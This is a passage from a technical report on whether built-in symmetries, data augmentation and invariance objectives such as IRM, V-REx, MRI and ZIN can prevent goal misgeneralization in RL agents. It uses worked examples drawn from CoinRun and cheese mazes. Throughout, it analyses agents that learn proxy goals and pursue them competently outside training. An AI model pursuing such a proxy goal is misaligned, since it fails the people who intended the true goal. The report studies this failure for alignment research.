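Whether orientation predicts the label seems to matter more. To check this, Lawrence and colleagues used a small untrained equivariant network to assign each example an orientation, then trained a second network to predict the label from the orientation alone. On ModelNet40 it predicted 12.5% of labels correctly, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On the QM9 properties they tested, orientation improved the predictions by only 2% to 5%. They also made orientation reveal the answer by turning each QM7b molecule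 so that its dipole pointed along a fixed axis. The ordinary network's error fell from 0.100 to 0.037, slightly below the equivariant model's 0.041.

This does not explain why symmetry helps so much on aligned molecules. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms recur at many angles even when whole molecules do not. When they split QM9 molecules into groups of one atom and its neighbours, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%, which is consistent with this idea but does not prove it.

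### Two ways for a correct symmetry to raise the error

A designer can also train an ordinary model and average its outputs over each orbit afterwards. If the data are symmetric, this never raises the average error. In the linear example it would reduce the error from 0.50σ² to 0.125σ², as Elesedy and Zaidi's formula predicts. If the data are not symmetric, Lawrence and colleagues prove that the error can grow without limit.

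The formula is easiest to follow with two features of variance 1. The first is invariant and determines the answer. The second changes sign under the group and has no effect on the answer, but it has correlation ρ with the first in the data. The ordinary model's expected error is 2σ²/(n − 3), and averaging changes it to σ²/((1 − ρ²)(n − 3)). At ρ = 0.99, the averaged model's error is about 25 times the ordinary model's. When the features are this correlated, the data barely determine how to split the weight between them. Ordinary training may give them weights of 3 and −2 instead of the correct 1 and 0, which does little harm while the features move together. Averaging removes the second feature's weight but leaves the first at 3, so the two errors no longer offset each other.

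Training with the symmetry avoids this problem. In the linear model, full augmentation is equivalent to using only the invariant features, and it always lowers the expected error when there are enough examples (n > d + 1), even if the data are lopsided.

When there are more features than examples, augmentation can hurt even if the true function is invariant. Even without lopsided data, the error with augmentation rises sharply when the number of invariant features is close to the number of examples, just as the error of ordinary regression does when the total number of features is close to the number of examples. Augmentation can also hurt when features are correlated. A non-invariant feature can help predict the answer if it correlates with an invariant feature that determines the answer, and augmentation removes that help. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, in the limit of strong correlation,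 augmentation does worse than no augmentation if there are more invariant features than examples and fewer correlated directions than examples. They confirm this in a simulation with 100 examples, 500 features, 200 invariant directions and 50 correlated ones.

If imposing a symmetry lowers a model's accuracy, the symmetry may have removed a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the data without determining it. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of two interleaved spirals, each at its own height. Moving a point up or down does not change which spiral it belongs to, but an ordinary network can separate the spirals with a flat plane between the two heights. Augmenting the data with vertical shifts forces the network to learn the spirals' shape, which is harder, and its test accuracy falls. That loss is worth accepting if the heights might change after training. Lawrence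 and colleagues recommend using the equivariant method when the true function is equivariant and the model must handle out-of-distribution inputs, even if orientation predicts the labels.

### What saved data can and cannot settle about a goal

All these theorems bound average error on a stated distribution. A proxy goal causes harm on levels outside that distribution, which don't count toward the average. In the dish maze, where the cheese always lies on a dish during training, a mouse that has learned to go to the dish makes no errors on the training distribution. A symmetry that cut the data needed eightfold would only let the mouse learn this proxy goal from fewer levels.

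The linear model makes the gap explicit. Let c be the mouse's distance to the cheese and e its distance to the dish, and suppose the correct answer is c. Rotation changes neither distance. In training c = e, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and the least-squares solution with the smallest weights gives each feature one half. That solution fails once the dish and the cheese separate, however many levels the model was trained on. Lawrence and colleagues' error formulas do not cover this case because they assume that no feature is an exact combination of the others. If e were instead a feature that averages to zero under rotation, the symmetry constraint would set its weight to zero and c would get the full weight, consistent with the exclusion criterion.

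*The Structure Gap* (Patel and Soltanalian, 2026) proves a more general version of the same limit. For any finite training set, if an orbit contains no training example and the symmetry allows at least two different answers on it, then there are two equivariant functions that agree on all the training data but disagree on that orbit. Two such functions can be built by making them identical on every orbit that contains training data and giving them different allowed answers for one input in the orbit without any. The symmetry then determines their answers on the rest of that orbit. In the corner maze, training covers one of the 28 orbits of cheese positions, so equivariant functions that agree on the training data can still disagree on the other 27.

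Lawrence and colleagues' classifier test could give a designer a partial warning. If the walls and starting positions have no preferred direction, a classifier distinguishing the corner mazes from randomly rotated and reflected copies should have a best accuracy of 87.5%, because the cheese stays in the top-left corner in a quarter of the copies. That score would show that the training levels favour one place. On the dish mazes, the classifier would score 50%, since the dish and the cheese move together and no direction stands out. The test can also miss an existing preference. When the two spirals sat at fully separate heights, a small classifier scored only about 50%, because recognizing a shifted point required knowing which spiral it came from.

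These results suggest that a correct symmetry can strengthen an agent's skills while leaving its goal ambiguous, though this is an inference, since none of the theorems is about goals. Every training level rewards finding a way around walls, and the symmetry lets the agent learn more about that skill from each level. But if the proxy shares the symmetry, the transformed copies of a level that doesn't distinguish the proxy from the true goal won't distinguish them either. The symmetry might even make goal misgeneralization appear earlier, because an agent has to be competent before it can pursue the wrong goal well.

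The main counter-argument is that a designer can use the saved data for more varied levels. Suppose a mouse needs 80,000 levels to learn to navigate, and a symmetry cuts this to 10,000. The other 70,000 could vary the objects, layouts and positions, and some would probably distinguish between goals that the designer had not thought to separate. Relatively few of these distinguishing levels may be enough to prevent misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable reward. In most cases, these methods chose distinguishing levels more often. In the corner maze, they all prevented misgeneralization when 1% of the available levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary sampling needed about 10%.

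The counter-argument is stronger where each new setting takes money or labour to produce. CoinRun levels take almost no effort to generate, and a designer who knew to move the coin could have done so without any symmetry. But when a person has to demonstrate a task to a robot, a symmetry that spares them from demonstrating the same grasp at many angles leaves time to demonstrate it with other objects and in other rooms.

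## Invariant risk minimization in theory

Rotating or shifting the dish maze never separates the cheese from the dish. Invariance-seeking objectives might separate them, because these objectives compare training environments and don't need the designer to specify a transformation. The theorems about these methods cover predicting labels, not agents. Applying them to goal misgeneralization means treating reward as the label, the true goal as the feature that determines it, and the proxy goal as a spurious feature.

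### Direct causes predict equally well everywhere

Suppose a statistician predicts the level of a river from the rainfall upstream and the reading on a gauge. Rain causes the level, and the level causes the reading. If someone recalibrates the gauge, the relation between reading and level changes, but the relation between rain and level does not. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property of causes into a method for finding them. In the linear version, the outcome Y in each environment e follows

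Y^e = μ + X^e γ\* + ε^e

The weights γ\* are nonzero only for a set S\* of variables. The noise ε^e is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that no intervention acts on Y itself. This holds because changing other variables does not change the equation for Y.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the variables to see whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in all environments. It reports only the variables shared by all the subsets that pass. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, S\* passes with at least 95% probability. When S\* passes, the shared variables must all lie inside it, so the method reports a variable outside S\* at most 5% of the time.

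The guarantee holds for any set of environments, but the method may not identify any causes. This happens with a single environment, because even the empty subset passes. Peters and colleagues show that in a linear system with Gaussian noise, intervening separately on each variable other than Y identifies all of Y's direct causes. In some systems, a single intervention on a well-placed cause is enough. The method also needs a list of meaningful variables, which an image does not provide, because individual pixels do not cause a picture to show a cow. Each added variable also doubles the number of subsets.

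### From listed variables to learned features

IRM learns a representation instead of choosing among listed variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* illustrates the aim with three quantities. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is therefore a cause of Y and X₂ an effect. With two training environments, σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the best linear predictions of Y have these weights:

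| Inputs | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ stays the same across environments. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data, relies mostly on X₂ because X₂ follows Y more closely. Its error can grow without limit if X₂ later takes arbitrary values. Invariant causal prediction would not recover X₁ here either, since the noise in Y differs between environments. IRM requires only that the average of Y, given the representation, be the same in every environment.

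Let R^e(f) be the loss of predictor f in environment e, and let the predictor consist of a representation Φ with a classifier w on top. IRM is the problem

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of R^e(w̄∘Φ), for every training environment e

Invariant risk minimization is an optimization problem with two levels. The inner level finds the best classifier for each environment, given a representation Φ. The outer level searches for a Φ that lets one classifier be best in all environments and, among those, selects the one with the lowest total loss. The loss matters because a representation that discards all information can also satisfy the constraint.

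Solving the inner problem again at every step of the outer one is impractical for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_{w|w=1} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and R^e(Φ) is its loss in environment e. The classifier w is now a single number that multiplies every prediction, and IRMv1 fixes it at 1. The gradient ∇ measures how the loss in environment e would change if w moved slightly away from 1. It is zero when scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce that loss. Squaring the gradient penalizes deviations from zero in either direction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty, so IRMv1 is the same as ERM when λ = 0.

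*Invariant Risk Minimization* explains why a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, fails. If the representation shrinks X₂ to a small multiple c of itself, each environment's best classifier multiplies it by 1/c to compensate. The distance therefore grows as c approaches the correct value of zero, then drops abruptly when c reaches it. The gradient penalty has no such jump.

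The original guarantee covers linear models. The label is Y = Z₁·γ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the hidden features Z₁. The learner sees d features, which are a linear mixture of Z₁ and other hidden features Z₂, and Z₁ must be recoverable from the mixture. Z₂ may correlate with anything. The rank r of the representation Φ is the number of independent directions it keeps. If more than d − r + d/r training environments are in "linear general position", a representation that yields an invariant predictor in training also yields one in every environment that fits the model. General position means, roughly, that each environment adds a constraint the others do not imply. For d = 100, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 100 environments, and one of rank 50 needs more than 52.

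Splitting one dataset at random does not create different environments, because the parts have the same distribution. *Invariant Risk Minimization* offers no guarantee for nonlinear representations comparable to the one for linear representations, though two environments were often enough in its experiments.

### A feature that never fails

Two features are enough to show what IRM does with a reliable proxy. The calculation is original to this report, but its first case is a problem that *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses as a simplified form of Colored MNIST, a standard image test.

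The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Features A and B are also +1 or −1, and they are independent given the label. If a feature agrees with the label with probability p, its best weight in the log-odds is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Feature | Agreement with the label in the two environments | Best weight in each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% and 75% | 1.10 and 1.10 |
| B, varying | 90% and 80% | 2.20 and 1.39 |
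| B, stable | 99% and 99% | 4.60 and 4.60 |

In the first case, B's agreement with the label varies between environments, so no single weight on B is best in both. IRM therefore uses only A and is right 75% of the time in training, while ERM uses B and is right 85% of the time. If B agrees with the label only 10% of the time in a later environment, IRM works as intended and is still right 75% of the time, while ERM's accuracy falls to 10%.

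Suppose B instead agrees with the label 99% of the time in both environments. Predictors based on A, on B, or on both all satisfy the constraint, so IRM chooses the one with the lowest loss. The average cross-entropy is 0.562 with A alone, 0.056 with B alone and 0.051 with both, so IRM uses both. Because the features are independent given the label, their log-odds add. A's contribution has magnitude 1.10 and B's has magnitude 4.60, so B determines every prediction. When the two disagree, the predictor follows B with 97% confidence. The two environments also have the same distribution, so the constraint does not exclude the predictor that ERM would choose, and IRM returns it.

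Finally, suppose A and B both match the target perfectly in both environments. Under squared error, predicting A, predicting B and predicting their average all give zero loss. All three also satisfy the IRM constraint, so IRM does not favor any of them. The training process's inductive bias determines which one the model learns, as it does in ERM.

CoinRun's original training levels and the mazes with the cheese on the dish both correspond to the case with two perfect features. No way of sorting the CoinRun levels into batches could have made them informative. Under IRM, a feature counts as trustworthy if it is stable, and a proxy that never fails in training is completely stable.

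Invariant causal prediction is more cautious in this case. The subset containing only A and the subset containing only B both pass, but they share no variable, so the method identifies no cause. A designer could treat that result as a warning, but an agent still has to act. The method also fails to report A even when B varies between 90% and 80%, because the label is equally common in both environments and the empty subset therefore passes.

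### Why ordinary training uses a feature it does not need

A training set may include a few distinguishing levels, where the proxy fails. The true feature then predicts the label perfectly and the spurious one only usually does, so ERM could fit every example with the true feature alone. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why ERM often uses the spurious feature anyway, and finds two mechanisms. It studies linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, in which the true features determine the label and their distribution never changes. The spurious feature has two values and is independent of the true features given the label.

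One is geometric. Given enough time, gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that in image data, these weights grow with the number of examples. They did not explain the growth, but it means a classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority of examples, where that feature is right, and fitting the true features mainly to the minority where it is wrong.

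Let ρ be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority with true features only, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. When the spurious feature takes the values ±1, they prove that its weight w_sp satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/ρ − 1

If ρ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. As the minority grows, ρ rises towards 1, and the upper bound forces the weight to zero.

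The other mechanism is statistical and can occur even when the geometry is harmless. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability p. At the start of training, gradient descent increases its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later steps would undo this increase, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The spurious feature's influence relative to the true one declines only roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so training for a million units of time instead of a thousand halves it.

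To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took image datasets with equal numbers of majority and minority examples and duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication does not change the geometry, but the networks still became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. They also prove that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent.

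This may help explain why a few distinguishing levels are not always enough. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, although any share above zero makes the proxy imperfect. The link is speculative, because the theorems cover linear classifiers, while the mouse in the maze was controlled by a network trained on reward.

IRMv1 does not reliably correct such a leaning. With squared error, the gradient inside its penalty is the average of Φ(Φ − Y). This is zero whenever the predictions equal the labels on every training example, whichever features produced them. A network flexible enough to fit its training data exactly therefore incurs no penalty for using a spurious feature. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that attributes IRM's weak results with large networks mainly to overfitting. Agents that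 misgeneralize their goals usually perform almost perfectly in training, so the same problem could arise for them.

### How many environments it takes

Even without overfitting, invariant risk minimization may fail to detect a spurious feature that varies between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves this for a model with unlimited data from each environment. A label y is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with mean yμ_c in every environment. The spurious features are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment. The learner sees some invertible function of all these features.

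If that function is linear and the number of training environments E exceeds the number of spurious dimensions d_e, then, barring degenerate cases, every nontrivial linear solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. If the function is linear but E ≤ d_e, and the spurious means are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so it is the better solution under IRM's objective.

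The proof combines the spurious features into a single feature that looks stable. A combination p has the same best weight in every environment if p·μ_e is always the same multiple of σ_e². This gives one linear equation per environment and one unknown per spurious dimension, so a solution exists as long as there are at least as many spurious dimensions as environments.

For example, suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means are the label times (2, 1) in one environment and the label times (1, 2) in the other. The best weight on the first feature alone is 4 in one environment and 2 in the other, and the reverse holds for the second, so either feature alone fails IRM's test. Their sum passes because it has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, which makes its best weight 3 in both. The sum predicts the label correctly 98% of the time, compared with 84% for an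 invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. If the spurious means later change sign, the sum is right only 2% of the time. Adding a third environment with means (2, 2) would make the sum fail the test, since its best weight there is 4, and no other combination of the two features passes in all three.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor. Given a mild condition on label balance, this happens in every environment where the combined spurious signal is stronger than the invariant signal. They also criticize the guarantee in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because it depends on the rank of the representation, and nothing ties that rank to the solution the objective selects.

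A designer rarely knows d_e. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent learned two substitutes for the coin, and a video frame contains many more features that could correlate with reward. If each feature must vary independently across environments, two or three batches of levels will not be enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a nonlinear representation to construct a predictor that appears invariant only near the training data. They draw a ball around the center of each training environment in the space of spurious features. The representation keeps only the invariant features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the predictor behaves like the ERM predictor. In high dimensions, almost all training data fall inside the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of ball size, at most about four training inputs in a million fall outside, and the IRMv1 penalty shrinks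 with the square of that fraction. The predictor is therefore nearly optimal for the objective.

When a new environment's center is far enough from the training centers, almost all of its inputs fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, it misclassifies at least about 97.5% of inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not improve on ERM in this regime, because it works only where the training environments cover the test conditions.

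The construction proves that such a predictor exists and that the objective barely penalizes it, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that hardly overlap, so the representation can in effect memorize them. Still, the predictor has the same form as the policy of a mouse that goes to the cheese when the cheese is in a corner and to the top left otherwise.

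### When the practical version misses the invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a separate failure that can occur even with only one spurious feature, unlimited data and infinitely many environments. It comes from replacing IRM with IRMv1. In the example below, A agrees with the label 90% of the time, while B agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The full version of IRM uses A alone, but IRMv1 with a very large λ does not. The results are for squared error, with predictions given in the direction of A, and the last column is a test environment where B agrees only 10% of the time.

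| Method | Prediction when A and B agree | Prediction when they disagree | Loss, B at 80% | Loss, B at 75% | Loss, B at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on B more than ERM does, and its loss in the test environment is higher. This happens because the penalty is zero whenever the average squared prediction equals the average of prediction times label in each environment, even if individual predictions are wrong. For IRMv1's predictor, both averages are 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second. Yet where it predicts 0.96, the average label is 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other, and where it predicts 0.29, the average labels are 0.38 and 0.50. The predictor is overconfident when the features agree and underconfident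 when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the averages.

Adding environments doesn't help as long as B agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't help either, because reliance on B grows with λ. But all three predictors in the table always predict the label that A indicates, so each is right 90% of the time in the test environment. The failure distorts the predictor's confidence but not its choices, so it is weaker evidence about wrong goals than Rosenfeld and colleagues' examples.

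The full version of IRM can also choose badly between two invariant features. Kamath and colleagues construct a case where both features have a fixed relation to the label, but how often one of them is informative varies across environments. If that feature is informative throughout training, IRM selects it, even though the other has a better worst-case loss. This happens because the constraint requires a feature's value to imply the same thing about the label in every environment, but doesn't limit how often that value is informative.

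With finite data, even a truly stable correlation comes out slightly different in each environment, so an exact constraint tends to exclude every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues imitate this with three environments in which A should agree with the label 75% of the time but actually agrees 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, with similarly small errors in B. The only predictor that satisfies the exact form of IRMv1's constraint then outputs zero for every input. A moderate λ allows for such noise, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

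They also examine when an invariance found in training extends to unseen environments. Suppose a parameter determines the environment, and the data distribution changes continuously with that parameter. Even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change just outside their range. If the distribution is an analytic function of the parameter, its behaviour in one region determines its behaviour everywhere. In that case, if there are finitely many possible inputs, almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors of full IRM. A designer would need to know something of this kind about the world in which the agent will work.

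### Successors to IRM

V-REx, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes the variance of the losses across environments, according to Rosenfeld and colleagues. In the two-bit problem, it would penalize the predictor that IRMv1 fails to exclude, whose losses differ (0.15 and 0.17), but not the A-only predictor, whose losses are equal. But in the three-variable example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, V-REx would also penalize the correct predictor, whose squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other purely because of noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their theorems to V-REx, so it still needs many environments.

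Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, address the difficulty of the two-level problem and the restriction to linear classifiers. They give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average of them all. Training updates one classifier at a time, in the direction that lowers its own environment's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, no environment's loss can be lowered by changing its classifier alone. Since changing one classifier can turn the average into any function in the class, the average must be optimal in every environment, as IRM requires. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria and the invariant predictors coincide for any class of classifiers closed under addition and scaling, such as ReLU networks of arbitrary depth. In their experiments, the method matched or exceeded IRMv1's accuracy and varied much less between runs.

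Because the two sets coincide, the game has the same ambiguities as full IRM. Feature B, which agrees 99% of the time in every environment, is part of an equilibrium, and so is the combination of spurious features that looks stable because there are too few environments.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace IRMv1's failure to the form of its constraint, which makes two averages equal within each environment but allows both to change between environments. Their alternative, MRI, fixes the average prediction for a given label across environments, whereas IRM fixes the average label for a given prediction. MRI's practical version requires the average of prediction times label to be the same in all environments. In the two environments of the two-bit problem, that average is 0.698 and 0.665 for IRMv1's predictor, which therefore fails the requirement. The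 A-only predictor meets it, with an average of 0.64 in both.

Huh and Baidya prove, without assuming Gaussian noise, that practical MRI removes every spurious dimension in linear problems. The theorem still requires more environments than spurious dimensions, and the method assumes that labels are equally common in each environment. A proxy that is equally reliable in every environment also satisfies the new constraint.

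Another successor adds an information bottleneck to IRM, which limits how much the representation retains about the input. This discourages keeping a redundant feature, even one that satisfies the invariance condition. When A and B both predict the label perfectly, the bottleneck would favor a representation that keeps only the information needed for that prediction. But A alone and B alone each carry exactly one bit, so the bottleneck provides no basis for choosing the true feature over the other.

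### Learning without labelled environments

All these methods need someone to sort the data into environments. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) is meant to remove that requirement. It trains an ordinary model, uses it to divide the examples into environments, and then applies an invariance objective to them. This works if the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature, but if the model has learned the true feature, EIIL treats that feature as unstable and discards it. Lin and colleagues produced this failure in an image task by making color the true feature and digit shape the spurious one. EIIL's test accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ERM.

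They prove that no method can succeed in general from pooled inputs and labels alone. Suppose that in the pooled data, feature A agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature B 85%, independently given the label. One explanation is that A is stable at 75% while B agrees 80% of the time in half the data and 90% in the other half. Another is that B is stable at 85% while A agrees 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Both produce the same pooled distribution, but the feature to keep is A in the first case and B in the second. Any algorithm that sees only the pooled data must give the same answer in both cases, so it fails in at least one.

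Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. It uses this information to learn a division of the data that maximizes the invariance penalty, while training the predictor to keep the penalty small. In a simulation where a spurious correlation changed over time, ZIN came within a fraction of a percentage point of IRM's accuracy, though IRM had the true environments and ZIN had only the time of each example.

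Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features if and only if two conditions hold. First, once the invariant features are known, the extra information must not help predict the label. This rules out dividing the data by label or assigning each example to a group freely, as EIIL does. Second, for every spurious feature, some division of the data must make the feature's relation to the label vary between groups. If that relation is stable under every division, including the feature improves predictions without increasing the penalty, so the method keeps it.

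The original CoinRun levels violate the condition about spurious features, regardless of what a designer recorded about them, because the coin is always at the end. Adding a batch of levels with the coin elsewhere would meet the condition for the proxy of reaching the end, but the designer would have to make those levels, which already distinguish the proxy from getting the coin.

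## Experiments with equivariant networks

Langosco and colleagues' agents, which ran past the coin and the cheese, had part of a symmetry built in through their convolutional layers. But the proofs that rule out certain proxies assume that the whole policy is exactly equivariant, and these agents' policies were not.

### How a convolutional network recovers position

Most of the symmetry disappears in the dense layer after the convolutions. Langosco and colleagues based their network on a design called Impala. For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, Impala's last convolution produces 32 feature maps of 8 by 8 numbers. The network flattens these into a list of 2,048 numbers and connects each number to 256 units. Every connection has its own weight, so a coin on the left of the picture acts through different weights than the same coin on the right. This layer holds 84% of Impala's 626,256 parameters,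 as counted in *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025).

Trumpp and colleagues replaced the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average. They tested the change on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, and their largest network scored 17% higher than the largest Impala network on unseen levels, with 35% fewer parameters. This result shows greater skill, but not that the agent learned the intended goal. In Procgen's standard CoinRun levels, the coin lies at the far end in both training and testing, so an agent that merely runs right more reliably would also score higher.

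Pooling does not remove all information about position either. A filter near the edge of a picture needs values from beyond the edge, and most networks fill these in with zeros. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) identifies this zero padding as a key source of position information. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed that a network with one convolutional layer, a single 5 by 5 filter and global max pooling learned to tell perfectly whether an identical patch lay at the top left or the bottom right. If the filter responds two pixels above whatever it detects, its response to an object in the top row falls outside the picture and is lost, while its response to an object at the bottom remains. A ResNet-18, a deeper network commonly used to classify images, could still tell the two locations apart 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than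 any pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is from its nearest edge. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position survives global pooling because the network encodes it in the pattern of channels.

The pixel grid also disturbs the symmetry. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. Their method transforms the input very slightly, reverses the matching change in the output, and computes how fast the result departs from the original output. This rate is zero for an exactly equivariant network. In convolutional networks, much of the equivariance error came from layers that shrink the image and from non-linear functions. Both can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns, which then move by the wrong amount when the image shifts.

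Perfect shift equivariance would not have prevented the CoinRun agent's goal misgeneralization, because it rules out neither of the agent's proxies. In the maze, position in the image is a more direct cue to the upper right corner, although a network could also find that corner from the outer walls.

### A shortcut that shift symmetry removes

Kayhan and van Gemert also ran the closest thing to a proxy test of built-in symmetry. They trained small networks to tell whether a red block lay to the left of a green one or the other way round. In all 2,000 training images, red-left pairs were near the top and green-left pairs near the bottom, so height predicted the label as well as colour order did. One test set kept this arrangement and the other swapped it. The four versions of the network differed only in how they treated the image border:

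| Border treatment | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output same size as input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding (opposite edges joined) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zero padding, enlarged output that keeps every response | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks could detect position and learned to use height instead of colour order. The other two could not detect position, and did equally well on both test sets. This agrees with the exclusion criterion, since a vertical shift preserves the order of the colours but changes their height. The constraint also made the task harder. The best shift-invariant network scored ten points lower on familiar images, so a designer who looked only at that score would have rejected it.

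The networks were image classifiers, not goal-directed agents, so the experiment shows only that a built-in symmetry can remove a spurious feature that changes under that symmetry. If the red-left images had also been brighter, all four networks could have used brightness to classify them, because shifting an image doesn't change its brightness.

### Building a policy that turns with the maze

An exactly equivariant policy network needs the right constraint on every layer. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* gives a general recipe, which a small example can illustrate. Cheese lies in one of the four cells next to a mouse. The input is four numbers, one each for the cells above, right, below and left, with 1 for the cell containing the cheese and 0 for the others. The output is four scores, one for each move, in the same order. An unconstrained layer W has 16 weights, one for each cell-move pair.

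1. The designer states what each transformation does to the input and to the output. A clockwise quarter-turn sends "above" to "right", "right" to "below", and so on, and it cycles the four moves in the same way. Call these operations L_g on the input and K_g on the output.
2. The layer must satisfy K_g W = W L_g for every turn g. Turning the input and then applying the layer must give the same result as applying the layer and then turning the output.
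3. Averaging over the group converts any weights into weights that meet this condition: S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g, where |G| is the number of transformations. Suppose the four weights that link cheese on one side to a move towards that side start at 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. After averaging, all four equal 0.4. Only four of the 16 weights remain independent.
4. Repeating this with many random matrices, and then removing duplicates with a standard matrix decomposition, gives a set of basic patterns V_i. The layer becomes W = Σ c_i V_i, and training adjusts only the coefficients c_i.
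5. The designer stacks such layers. Hidden units come in groups of four that a quarter-turn cycles, and applying the same non-linear function to every unit preserves this.

Suppose training sets the weight for moving towards the cheese to 2, for moving away from it to −2, and for moving sideways to 0. When the cheese is above the mouse, applying softmax to these weights gives the mouse a 78% chance of moving up. When the cheese is to the right, the weights rotate with it, so the mouse has a 78% chance of moving right, even if the cheese was never on the right in training.

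Step 1 depends on the designer's assumptions. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) gives a similar quarter-turn example and stresses that the designer must define the rotation separately for observations and for actions. If the designer carelessly declared that a turn cycles the moves but leaves the observation unchanged, the constraint would force the mouse to choose all four moves with equal probability.

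A network can also acquire symmetries that nobody intended. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, found this risk in the critic, which estimates future reward from a state and an action. The estimate should stay the same when the state and action rotate together. But if the last layer is linear and its inputs are groups of units whose values cycle within each group under rotation, the estimate also stays the same when only the state rotates. For the mouse, the critic would then give moving up the same estimate whether the cheese was above or below. Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking the maximum over each group of units, a nonlinear operation.

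### Faster learning on ordinary tasks

*MDP Homomorphic Networks* tested equivariant networks on three tasks. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and mirroring the scene swaps left and right pushes. In a 7 by 7 grid world with quarter-turn symmetry, the agent chases randomly moving prey. In the video game Pong, flipping the picture vertically swaps the up and down moves. On all three tasks, the equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary networks of similar size, over 15 to 25 runs per task. In Pong, they also learned faster than ordinary networks trained with data augmentation.

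The Pong comparison covers only the first 15 million frames, whereas training typically runs for 50 to 200 million, so it measures early learning speed. A Pong network with equivariant early layers and ordinary later ones also learned faster than a fully ordinary network, but the same design helped much less on Breakout. None of these experiments gave the agent a proxy goal it could have learned instead of the intended one. In the grid world, the prey started at random positions, so moving in a fixed direction could not have been a proxy for pursuing the prey.

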